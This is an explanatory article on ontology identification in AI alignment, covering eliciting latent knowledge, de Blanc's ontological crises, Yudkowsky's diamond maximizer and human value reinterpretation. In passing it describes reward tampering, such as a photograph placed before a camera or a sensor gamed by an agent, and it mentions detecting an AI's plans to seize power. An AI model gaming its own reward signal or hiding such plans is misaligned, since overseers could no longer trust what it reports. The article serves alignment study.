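# Ontology identification in AI alignment: matching a machine's concepts to human ones, in practice and in the worst case

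## What ontology identification is and which alignment proposals need it

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correct mapping from the concepts an AI system uses to describe the world to the concepts people use. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. People state their goals in words such as "diamond", "person" or "safe". A system that has learned to predict the world from data may contain no variable for any of these words, so anyone who wants it to act on such a goal, or to answer a question about it, needs a way to translate between its concepts and human ones.

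In AI alignment, an ontology is the set of variables and concepts that an agent, human or machine, uses to describe the world. Elsewhere in computing, an ontology is a formal representation of a domain of knowledge, and *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the word in that sense. Computer scientists also match ontologies of this second kind, and since 2004 the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has given them a common framework for comparing methods that pair up the entries of two ontologies. Those methods start from two written files that anyone can open, whereas in ontology identification the machine's ontology is somewhere in the weights of a trained network and nobody has written down the human one.

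### World models and goals

A world model is an internal representation of the environment that an AI system can use to evaluate a decision before acting on it. The model represents the state of the world. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) explains that physicists and roboticists use "state" to mean a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object's position, velocity and other properties. An agent inside the world gets only observations, which are partial views such as a camera image, and has to infer the rest of the state. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers from observations but never observes directly.

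A Bayes net is a simple kind of world model. It consists of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. It also specifies the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables that point to it. Given the values of the variables that the agent has observed, the net determines the probabilities for all the others. Real neural networks are messier, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) deliberately uses Bayes nets as simplified models of how both a machine and a person represent the world, because a method that fails in the simple case cannot be a general solution.

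A goal also has to be stated in some vocabulary. A utility function assigns a number to each state, higher for better, and an agent that optimises it picks the actions with the highest expected number. Since nobody can write down such a function for human values, developers often train a substitute on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the system by trial and error so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

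An ontology mismatch occurs when the AI's concepts don't correspond one by one to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids, and an AI that represents only atoms. They also imagine an AI with higher-level concepts than people use, which makes long-range social predictions from principles about how ideas spread and has no variable for what an individual person believes or wants.

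### The argument from types

Suppose that developers plan to align an AI in two steps. They obtain a model of human values, by whatever means, and then they build a system that optimises for it. (This is one family of plans among several, perhaps not the most promising, but a large one.) Write S_human for the set of states of the world as people describe them, and S_AI for the set of states as the AI describes them. Human values then form a function of this type:

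U_human : S_human → ℝ

The AI plans by predicting where its actions lead, and its predictions are elements of S_AI. To rank them it needs a function of a different type:

U_AI : S_AI → ℝ

Handing the first function to a planner that needs the second is a type error, like passing a street address to a routine that expects a temperature. What closes the gap is a translation map, τ, which takes a state as the AI describes it and returns the state as people would describe it, τ : S_AI → S_human. The developers can then define

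U_AI = U_human ∘ τ

which means: translate first, then evaluate. The map runs from machine to person, so it can throw detail away. A great many machine states may land on the same human state, and nobody has to recover the machine's description from the human one.

Little of this depends on what form human values take or whether the two steps happen in sequence. If human values only rank outcomes, without assigning them numbers, the AI still has to translate two predicted states before it can tell which ranks higher. (The ranking may also be inconsistent, which is a separate problem.) If the steps overlap, so that a system optimises its current model of human values while still improving that model, it needs τ at every moment.

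τ is easy to define in a small example from Christiano and colleagues, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's world model has one variable for each position (x, y, z), recording what is there. The person's model has a single variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Suppose the room is 10 cells long, wide and high, and the vault is the block of cells whose coordinates all lie between 1 and 4. To answer "is the diamond in the vault?", τ searches the 1,000 cells for the diamond, checks whether its coordinates fall within the block, and sets the person's variable. A diamond at (3, 2, 4) yields "inside the vault", which U_human might score as 1, while a diamond at (9, 2, 1) yields a different value, which it might score as 0.

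This τ would take a few lines of code, but it quickly grows in harder cases. A robber's pack moves, so no fixed list of coordinates defines it, and τ has to find the pack among the cells before it can check whether the diamond is inside. If each cell records only which atom is there, τ must also contain a definition of diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which poses the problem for an imagined agent that makes diamonds, defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the AI's world model has no variables for positions, τ cannot work by looping over cells.

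Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise account of what makes one τ correct and another wrong, nor even a general reason to expect that the right functions exist. Informally, they suppose that the machine's model and the human model both predict well because each corresponds somehow to reality, and that the right τ goes from the machine's model to reality and from there to the human model. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person wants to know whether this is the chair she sat in a minute ago. No variable in the AI's model stands for a chair that persists. The right answer is still yes if nobody has touched the chair, and it would be plainly wrong to tell her that nothing had happened if someone had swapped it for a lookalike. Christiano and colleagues limit what they call narrow elicitation to questions like hers, which a person already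 understands and which have an unambiguous answer. They set aside borderline cases and concepts that people do not yet have.

### In practice and in the worst case

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), names learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as its core difficulty. Whether this difficulty is serious depends on which systems are being considered. The question can be asked in practice, about the systems that current training methods actually produce, or in the worst case, about any system that training could produce, however unfamiliar its internal workings.

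If 999 of 1,000 training runs yield a network with an easily found diamond variable, and one yields a network with nothing of the kind, a method that looks for the variable works very well in practice but fails in the worst case. A comment in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* explains the logic of the worst-case worry using two settings that agree on every easy, labelled example but differ in the correct answer to some further question. The labels are the same in both settings, so a method that must never give a false assurance has to answer "no" to that question in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. In practice, one setting may be far likelier than the other, and a method can usually get the answer right by assuming the likelier one.

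*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem leaves open how often such training works.

Christiano and colleagues choose the worst case because a strategy that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. They report that some people who expect things to go well in practice seem to think the mapping will be easy even for very capable systems. Others seem to think it will eventually become a problem, but that weaker systems, which people can still supervise, will have helped to solve it by then. Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who expected the problem to be real and was content to leave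 it unsolved.

### Where the translation sits in each proposal

Few alignment proposals mention τ, but many contain it implicitly. The clearest example is RLHF on videos, where an evaluator scores clips of the system's behavior and a reward model learns to predict the scores. The evaluator scores each clip by what she believes happened in it, so the learned reward is U_human applied to an implicit τ that maps a video to what a viewer would believe on seeing it. This translation is easy to miss because the network takes pixels as input, so no step seems to require one. Christiano and colleagues call a component that answers questions with what a human viewer would believe a human simulator, as opposed to a direct translator, which answers with what the AI's internal state implies.

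The implicit map cannot distinguish between states that produce the same video. Let s₁ be a state in which the diamond is in the vault, and s₂ a state in which a thief has taken it and fixed a photograph of it in front of the lens, so that both produce the same video v. Any reward that depends only on the video is the same for s₁ and s₂, even though the evaluator would value them differently if they knew the facts. More clips and more careful scoring will not separate the two states. The AI's world model may well separate them, because a model that correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft has to represent the photograph somehow. But it represents the photograph in its own concepts rather than the evaluator's.

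A better theory of human error would not give the developers τ. With enough cognitive science, researchers could work out how people's choices depart from their preferences and infer the true preferences from the flawed choices. But even if this succeeded completely, the result would be an exact U_human, which is still a function on S_human.

One technical reply is to move the translation into the model of how people act on their values. Suppose a person's behaviour is π = d(U_human), where the planner d turns values into behaviour, mistakes included. The same behaviour can be written as π = d′(U_AI), where a new planner d′ includes the translation. On the first reading, the person who approves the doctored video has not understood the state of the world. On the second, her values concern the real diamond and her planner is biased towards approving whenever a diamond appears on screen. Both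 readings fit the data equally well, so in a trivial sense a good enough model of irrationality suffices. But d′ can now be almost anything, including a planner that implies people want whatever they happen to do. A type check will not exclude that planner, because its inputs and outputs have the right form. To narrow down d′, researchers would have to connect human biases to the AI's world model, which is the translation problem again. If they had solved that problem, they could tell the evaluator about the photograph, and much of the modelling of her mistakes would be unnecessary.

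*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is unusual in stating the map between ontologies explicitly. It represents an AI's behaviour by two lists of feature strengths, one in the ontology of a large pretrained model and one in the ontology of the human evaluator, and assumes that a linear map Ψ converts the first list into the second. A linear map is fixed once its values are known on enough independent examples, so the behaviour that people understand can determine the values of behaviour that they do not, provided that the understood cases vary enough. This result depends mostly on the assumption of linearity, and experiments are needed to test whether real ontologies are even approximately linearly related.

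Debate and amplification are meant to help the evaluator. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and developers train a new system to match the combined answer. Both rely on breaking a task down until a person can check the smallest pieces, and they need τ for the pieces that concern plain facts about the world. "Is the diamond still there?" does not split into anything easier if only a world model in an unfamiliar ontology tracks the diamond. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the problem remains even if every other assumption these methods need is granted. They argue that training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain to people why a given protein folds as it does.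 Developers with only enough computation for the first would then have predictions that no chain of arguments simple enough for people to check could reproduce.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, also needs ontology identification. If a researcher finds the neuron that is active when the diamond is in the room, she can read the answer from it and need not train anything to report it. But calling it the diamond neuron asserts part of τ, and she has to rule out that it tracks whether a person would think the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues consider it an open question how complicated interpretations will have to become and how to decide which of them are right. Ontology identification is also needed for the plan to find a network's own concept of human values and direct its planning at that, and for the plan to catch deception by checking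 whether a system is working out if it could seize power. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that researchers who could translate an alien world model by hand would probably have a mathematical specification of translation, which they could then build into the AI so that it interpreted their orders as they meant them.

The case for needing ontology identification is weaker for corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off, and building one does not require a full model of human values. Much of the hope rests on the idea that the target is large. A roughly corrigible system would help its operators make it more so, and the right behaviour should be obvious in most situations even to a system that could never infer everything people care about. If so, corrigibility requires much less translation between human concepts and the system's own,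 though probably still some, since "operator" and "correct" are human concepts too. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the extreme case, in which human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into the system's ontology, for instance because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. In that case value alignment fails, as does reliable instruction following, because the system cannot represent what the words mean, and corrigibility has only a conditional chance of working.

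### How a proposal can answer, and whether the question is worth asking

This suggests that every alignment proposal should include an explanation of how it deals with ontology identification, though it doesn't show that every proposal must solve the problem. At least four kinds of explanation are acceptable.

1. The proposal solves the translation problem explicitly, for example with a trained component that answers questions honestly from the AI's internal state.
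2. No part of the proposal is meant to translate, but a translation happens somewhere in it. Its authors should then be able to find that τ and examine it as strictly as an explicit one.
3. The proposal avoids the problem by some clever idea, and its authors can state the idea.
4. Developers will use the AI only where a viewer's impression is good enough, because people can judge those outcomes correctly from what they see.

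The fourth answer is reasonable, but it is likely to cause the most disagreement because people may have very different views about which tasks are safe. Anyone who gives this answer should therefore list the tasks they consider safe.

One candidate for the third answer is to leave the problem to simulated people. Training a model to imitate human judgment does not require τ, since RLHF can produce such a model without anyone intending it. Developers could run many such simulated people for a long time and have them work out the translation. This has some appeal because Christiano and colleagues suppose that people with full access to an alien model might recognise the true correspondence within a few years, far faster than they could have built the model themselves, and simulation could provide that time. The developers would still have to make sure that they had simulated people and not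 a hostile AI that behaves like people when tested. That check may itself involve some ontology identification, though perhaps of a more limited and easier kind. The proposal also does not explain how the simulated researchers would know that they had found the right translation.

A broader objection is that the argument from types is correct but useless. Machine learning's no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems are true, but every successful algorithm gets around them somehow, and hardly anyone builds better algorithms by thinking about them. Similarly, many problems that are intractable in the worst case are easy in the typical one. Perhaps ontology identification is also an obstacle that engineers will get past without noticing.

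The first of two replies is that the concept has already been useful. It shows that modelling human irrationality, laborious as that is, would not fully specify what people want, because the result still has to be expressed in some ontology. It also shows that several seemingly unrelated problems (informing evaluators, locating values inside a network, detecting deceptive plans, deciding whether a neuron has the right label) are closely related, since each can be stated as a search for τ. This defends the concept only as a useful way to organise the work, and for some of those problems, including deception, it may not be the best place to start.

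The second reply accepts that the comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems could be apt if ordinary training produced the right translation by default. Explaining why the mapping will be easy is a good fifth answer to the question put to every proposal. But researchers can disregard the no-free-lunch theorems because they have seen learning algorithms generalise well on an enormous range of real problems. The algorithms can do this because the real world is far more regular than the average over all possible worlds. In 2022, when this exchange took place, researchers had no comparable record for translation between ontologies.

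## First attempts to carry a goal over to a new world model, 2011 to 2016

When an agent replaces its world model, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the new one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and proposed a procedure for resolving it. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His agent starts with a model, O₀, that its programmers understand, and they write a utility function over the states of O₀. The agent later concludes that another model, O₁, is more accurate. The utility function has no values for the states of O₁, so the agent cannot rank its plans.

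Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but if the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms. This is the same type error as in the previous section, except that both ontologies now belong to the machine, instead of one to the machine and one to humans.

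The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses to explain them. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc considers only finite state models. Such a model has n hidden states that the agent never observes directly. For each action x, an n × n matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes that action. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The two models have the same actions and possible readings, since those depend on the agent's body, and the procedure uses them to match the states.

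1. Take a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It does the work of the translation map τ, except that it returns a probability for each old state. Take a second map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.
2. Check whether each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of action x in the new model, translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The outcome, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. The old model should also predict the right sensor readings after translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same must hold with the models exchanged.
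3. Add up the errors and search for the pair of maps that makes the total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

4. Carry the old utility across as U₁ = U₀ ∘ φ. Each new state gets the average utility of the old states that φ matches it with, weighted by their probabilities.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. For two probability distributions it is D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly q does as a forecast when the outcomes really follow p. It is zero if the two agree. (The paper prints φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the two sensor terms. That looks like a slip, because the matrices in de Blanc's own example have the wrong dimensions for those products, and his text describes the version above.)

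De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, it can step left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values. The searches ended in several different local optima, and the best of them gave this map:

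| New square | Matching old square under φ | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect, but the maps are much less exact than this suggests. A four-square model cannot imitate a five-square one exactly, so any maps the search finds will have some error. Suppose the agent is on the middle square of the five and steps right, which takes it to square 4 with certainty. In the old model, its starting position translates to old square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, and the step takes it to old square 3 or 4. The second map sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283, and it sends old square 4 to new square 5. The translated prediction therefore gives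 the correct square a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, and gives square 5 about 0.50.

The error does no harm here because the sensors distinguish the goal square from the others. If the goal had been to stand on the third square of four, φ would have given utility 1 to the fourth square of five and about 0.5 to the third. That is reasonable if the programmers meant "one step from the right end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left", and the matrices contain no information about which they meant.

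A more serious weakness is that the objective depends only on how states respond to actions and what readings they produce. Suppose O₀ has one state with a diamond in a display case and another with a glass copy, and the two are interchangeable in every transition and sensor reading. Swapping them in both maps leaves the total error unchanged, so the procedure could just as easily assign the diamond's value to the glass. A reward based on video does not distinguish a diamond from a photograph of one for the same reason.

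De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do with continuous models, with models that use time steps of different lengths, and with agents whose sensors or motors change. He also suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values in such cases. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was premature while so many philosophical problems remained. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. De Blanc fixed the order by treating each model's own matrices as the truth, but gave no reason for preferring this measure to others.

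### The diamond maximizer

In the corridor, both models are small and the programmer wrote both. The harder case is an agent in the real universe that may discover physics its programmers do not know. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the research at MIRI, asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe into diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. If nobody can write the program even for diamond, then the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason it is hard to give them to a machine.

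Yudkowsky also grants the program unlimited computing power. With ordinary computers, the designer would have to find efficient ways to model the world and search for plans, which is more or less the whole problem of building a general AI. In a simplified version the program runs on a computer that the rest of the universe cannot damage, and meets no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky thinks that ontology identification is then probably the main difficulty left. (Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the real one.)

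The usual model of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could turn its actions into its observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that contradict what it has observed, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its designers know what each program's outputs mean, because the outputs have to match known data such as a webcam feed, but they know nothing about what goes on inside the program. Even if the best program contained a perfect simulation of every atom, there would be no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published his articles on the subject, gives the extreme case of a program that predicts the webcam feed by simulating another universe, in which a superintelligent civilisation works out what the webcam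 will show.

Yudkowsky's next agent, AIXI-atomic, avoids this by considering only universes made of classical atoms. Suppose every hypothesis lists the atoms, labels each carbon atom with the number 6, and records which other atoms each one is bonded to. The utility function counts the atoms labeled 6 that are bonded to exactly four others labeled 6. This function works on any hypothesis the agent can consider, and the agent makes diamonds as long as classical physics fits the evidence.

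Then the agent observes experiments that reveal nuclear physics. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. Yudkowsky called this step utility rebinding and knew of no formula for it. AIXI-atomic cannot consider a universe of nuclei, so the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer, and its behavior in ours is hard to predict.

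Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses would not help if the utility function were still defined in terms of atoms of type 6. It would detect no carbon in those universes and return 0 for each, so they would add nothing to the expected utility of any action. Even if the evidence left the classical hypotheses with a combined probability of one in a billion, the agent would choose its actions entirely by their results in the classical universes, just as if it did not believe in the quantum ones.

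The programmers could write the utility function in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A real agent would also run into the problem long before it discovered new physics, because it would revise its representation whenever it found a more efficient one.

Even with the right physics, an agent can meet cases that its old goal did not cover. Once it knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons, but an agent that started with atoms as its basic objects would have no such clause. He compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Such decisions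 depend partly on what we choose to value, so he suggests separating these borderline cases from the more technical task of finding at least the ordinary carbon.

### Ways to find the diamond

One of Yudkowsky's suggestions is a "transparent prior", which restricts the agent to hypotheses that people can read, without committing it to a particular physics. The hypotheses could be dynamic Bayesian networks, which are Bayes nets that describe a sequence of moments. These can represent any computation with limited memory, so the restriction rules out little, and their arrows let a program look up what caused a given picture. But the best network might work by simulating another program that simulates the world, which would make the diamonds hard to find again. Yudkowsky hopes for a richer language, in which the simplest accurate hypothesis would already have a category for diamond.

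The programmers still need a way to find that category among hundreds of thousands of others. They could describe what they are looking for, for example as a thing made of three kinds of unit, six of each, and bonded to four similar things, and rerun the search whenever the model changed. But they would have to guess how the agent represents carbon, and several categories might fit the description.

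They could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever caused the pictures of diamonds. But many things cause a picture, including the light that reached the camera and the pressure that formed the stone. Yudkowsky also warns of a problem he credits to Christiano. An AI that can reason about distant superintelligences has to consider that one of them may be simulating it. If the AI cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation, the superintelligence can choose what the most probable cause of the AI's observations is.

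When several categories fit, Yudkowsky would have the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, which is safer than optimising some mixture of them. But the agent has to know what a programmer is. If it defines programmers as made of carbon atoms, it will be unable to find anyone to ask once it discovers quantum fields. A commenter on the article objects that the agent must have learned what a programmer is by some method, and could presumably use the same method again under the new physics. The commenter suspects that the whole difficulty comes from the diamond example, which makes it tempting to write the goal directly into a model of the world. Everyone agrees that this would fail for real values, so studying ontology identification would need some other justification. This is a strong objection to rebinding by hand, but it assumes that the original learning method will still pick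 out the right thing in unfamiliar conditions.

Yudkowsky's last suggestion relies on a realistic agent using several levels of description, such as wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. If the programmers attached the goal to the higher-level concept of diamond, the goal might survive a change in the agent's model of the underlying physics. In 2015 nobody had a theory of probability for such multi-level models, even assuming unlimited computing power, and Yudkowsky thought a working example with just two levels would be major progress.

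Still, he counted ontology identification among the problems that developers are more likely to avoid in practice. He reasoned that if an AI runs on known algorithms and changes its representation slowly enough for programmers to keep up, they may be able to update the goal themselves.

### Soares and the problem of keeping score

The problem also arises for anyone who wants to say how well an agent has done. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, begins with a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed:

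LH(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) · R_M(A)

Here M is a program that serves as the agent's environment, ⟨M⟩ is its length in bits, and R_M(A) is the total reward that agent A collects in M. An agent scores high if it collects a lot of reward across many environments, with simple environments counting for more.

Nate Soares, also at MIRI, points out that this measures skill at getting rewards, not skill at achieving goals. A high-scoring agent may put a photograph in front of its own camera, like the thief in the vault. More expensive sensors only make cheating harder, and designers are bad at foreseeing how a powerful search will cheat. He cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator. The search instead produced a circuit that worked as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

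Scoring the agent on diamonds would require replacing R_M(A) with the amount of diamond over time. But the environment is an arbitrary program, so finding the atoms in it is as hard as it was with AIXI. Soares thinks an accurate model of our world must contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, although the correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases. Ontology identification is therefore part of stating the agent's problem, even if the agent never changes its model. Soares cites de Blanc's work as a preliminary examination of the question, which he considers open.

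### Christiano's case for avoiding the problem

In *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, Jessica Taylor described an AI that watches how a person behaves and infers both the ontology the person uses and a utility function on it. The AI could then imitate the person, or look for the plan that seems best according to the person's world model. Looking for the best plan could already achieve more than the person could alone, since an AI can find the solution to a puzzle that a person can only check. To use its own better predictions as well, the AI would need a map from its ontology to the human one. Taylor used de Blanc's construction, with the person's ontology in place of the agent's old one, and referred to his paper for a way to find the map. She was pessimistic that any map would be good enough. For instance, people want to keep control of their own lives, so if the AI manipulates someone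 in a history, the map would have to translate that history to one where the person has little autonomy.

In comments on the post, Christiano disagreed with MIRI's general approach. As he understood it, MIRI thought ontology identification was a sensible place to start because any solution to alignment would have to deal with it. He thought that, for the same reason, finding a special-case solution first would not help much. He also suspected that inferring people's goals from their behaviour was an ill-posed problem, and wanted designs that did not depend on solving it. The ones he knew of defined everything in terms of what people would do or say, and he expected them to avoid ontology identification too.

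His main example was the approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. It has no utility function over states of the world, so there is nothing to translate when its model changes. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Christiano's plan for making such agents powerful. An overseer who judged outcomes directly might have to evaluate the entire future of the universe. He would instead start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together, which works only if each overseer can recognise a better overseer.

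Taylor thought a few researchers might produce useful models for goals like diamond within a few years. Christiano doubted that multi-level maps would be enough, because much of what people know does not reduce to facts at any level of physical detail. He said that facts about his dog do follow from the physical data and the laws of physics, but that nobody represents them that way.

He acknowledged in the same exchange that his alternative, imitating people or choosing plans by the human ontology, works well only if people can come to understand the world as well as the AI does. He was more optimistic about achieving that than about finding the map. By 2021, when he co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he was arguing that methods for helping overseers could still leave the AI with knowledge the overseers could not access.

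### What the early work took for granted

De Blanc, Yudkowsky and Soares all start from a goal somebody has written down. Taylor's AI learns the goal from behaviour, but her analysis still describes both ontologies as explicit lists of states, with known rules for how one state leads to another. De Blanc's procedure needs the matrices of both models, and Yudkowsky's proposals depend on hypotheses that a program can search. Yudkowsky recognised that programmers might not be able to read the agent's representation, and he meant his transparent priors to prevent this.

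At the time, few developers had a practical reason to question these assumptions. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, found little literature on the problem and explained why it had not yet troubled programmers. They either designed a system's representation themselves or, with neural networks, controlled the parameters and tested the results, and intervening by hand was easier than automating the repair. Pärnpuu expected this to change once systems could learn things programmers had not anticipated. A large neural network trained to predict its observations has no hand-written list of states, so de Blanc's procedure would have no human-readable model to start from.

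## How people cope when their own concepts change, and whether machines could do the same

De Blanc suggested that researchers study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Someone who learns in a physics lesson that a solid table is mostly empty space still puts plates on it, and someone who comes to believe that the self is a process in the brain usually keeps saving for retirement. People don't do this by searching for the pair of maps with the smallest total error, as de Blanc's agent did in the corridor example. If they have some other general method for carrying their values over, a machine could perhaps use it too.

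### Dai's robot and Yudkowsky's warm summer

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of objects such as coins, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

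Dai argued that human world models resemble the robot's original one. They treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic things, and they represent pain as something like a label attached to a person. This makes selfishness easy, because a person only has to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

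Yet people who learn particle physics don't crash. As far as Dai could tell, this is because they keep their old model and values instead of upgrading them, and add rules for consulting the new physics in the few circumstances where it improves a prediction. He thought this rather clever, since they don't have to decide which patterns of particles are pain.

The robot's designers could do the same by keeping the household model for judging outcomes and using particle physics only for predictions. But the robot's judgments would then leave out some of what the particle model represents. Suppose a chocolate coin in gold foil is lying under the sofa. The particle model represents what is inside the foil, since it correctly predicts that the coin will melt on a radiator. The household model records only shape and colour, so the robot collects the coin as money. To use what the particle model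 represents, the designers need a rule for identifying a "real coin" from its particles, and that rule is part of τ.

One commenter on Dai's post thought that people already have the map τ, which is perception. Perception turns the world into a mental picture and judgment assigns that picture a value, so together they form U_human ∘ τ. This works for any physics, but it has the same weakness as a reward based on video, because a good enough photograph of a diamond counts as a diamond.

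Dai did not expect the human trick to last. It relies on a world in which each person has one body and one mind, and he doubted that it would extend to a future with minds that exist in countless copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. Another commenter gave the example of someone who wants every person's views to count equally and has to decide how to weigh them after some people have copied themselves. Dai also took seriously the possibility that no good translation exists. People dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled scheme, and evolution may have put human world models together too haphazardly for any principled scheme to fit. (A reader objected that the trouble was more likely the opposite, with far too many schemes that fit.)

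Yudkowsky was more hopeful. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he supposes that people value warmth for its own sake, and that scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He recommends concluding that this motion is what heat always was, and valuing it accordingly, rather than despairing that heat doesn't exist. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, Y inherits the value of X, so a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

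He offers this as advice and doesn't claim that people follow it. He also concedes that logic alone can't support it, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent as one that cared about moving particles. So he appeals to the intuitions of people who haven't settled on a rule, and who will probably agree that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

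The default needs adjusting in some cases. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with that of fireplaces, they would have to decide whether the value carries over to both. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory around it, Yudkowsky would have them go back to the feeling about warmth they had before the theory and start again from there. They shouldn't look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity.

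He gives the same advice to someone who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. Loss of faith is the standard human example of an ontological crisis, and it appears as one in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *ontological crisis*. Dai thought it was a mild crisis at most, because a world of people and matter is very like a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. That seems right about the world model, but it may underrate the effect on the values of a believer who derived every duty from God's will.

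Yudkowsky's rule is of limited use for a machine because it applies only after somebody has found out what Y is. He chose heat as an example partly because the connection is easy to picture. Fast particles bump into slow ones and speed them up, so heat flows from hot things to cold ones. With a trained network, the whole difficulty is finding the Y that corresponds to "diamond". Once the developers have found it, hardly anyone would object to transferring the value to it.

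### How people get by

People often just repair a concept when they meet a case it doesn't clearly cover. Thomas Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, mentions the discovery of an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young. People couldn't tell whether it was a mammal from the meaning of the word they had learned. Zoologists eventually decided that it was, and after that "mammal" meant something slightly different. This repair is ad hoc, meaning that it handles the cases met so far and comes with no argument that it will handle others.

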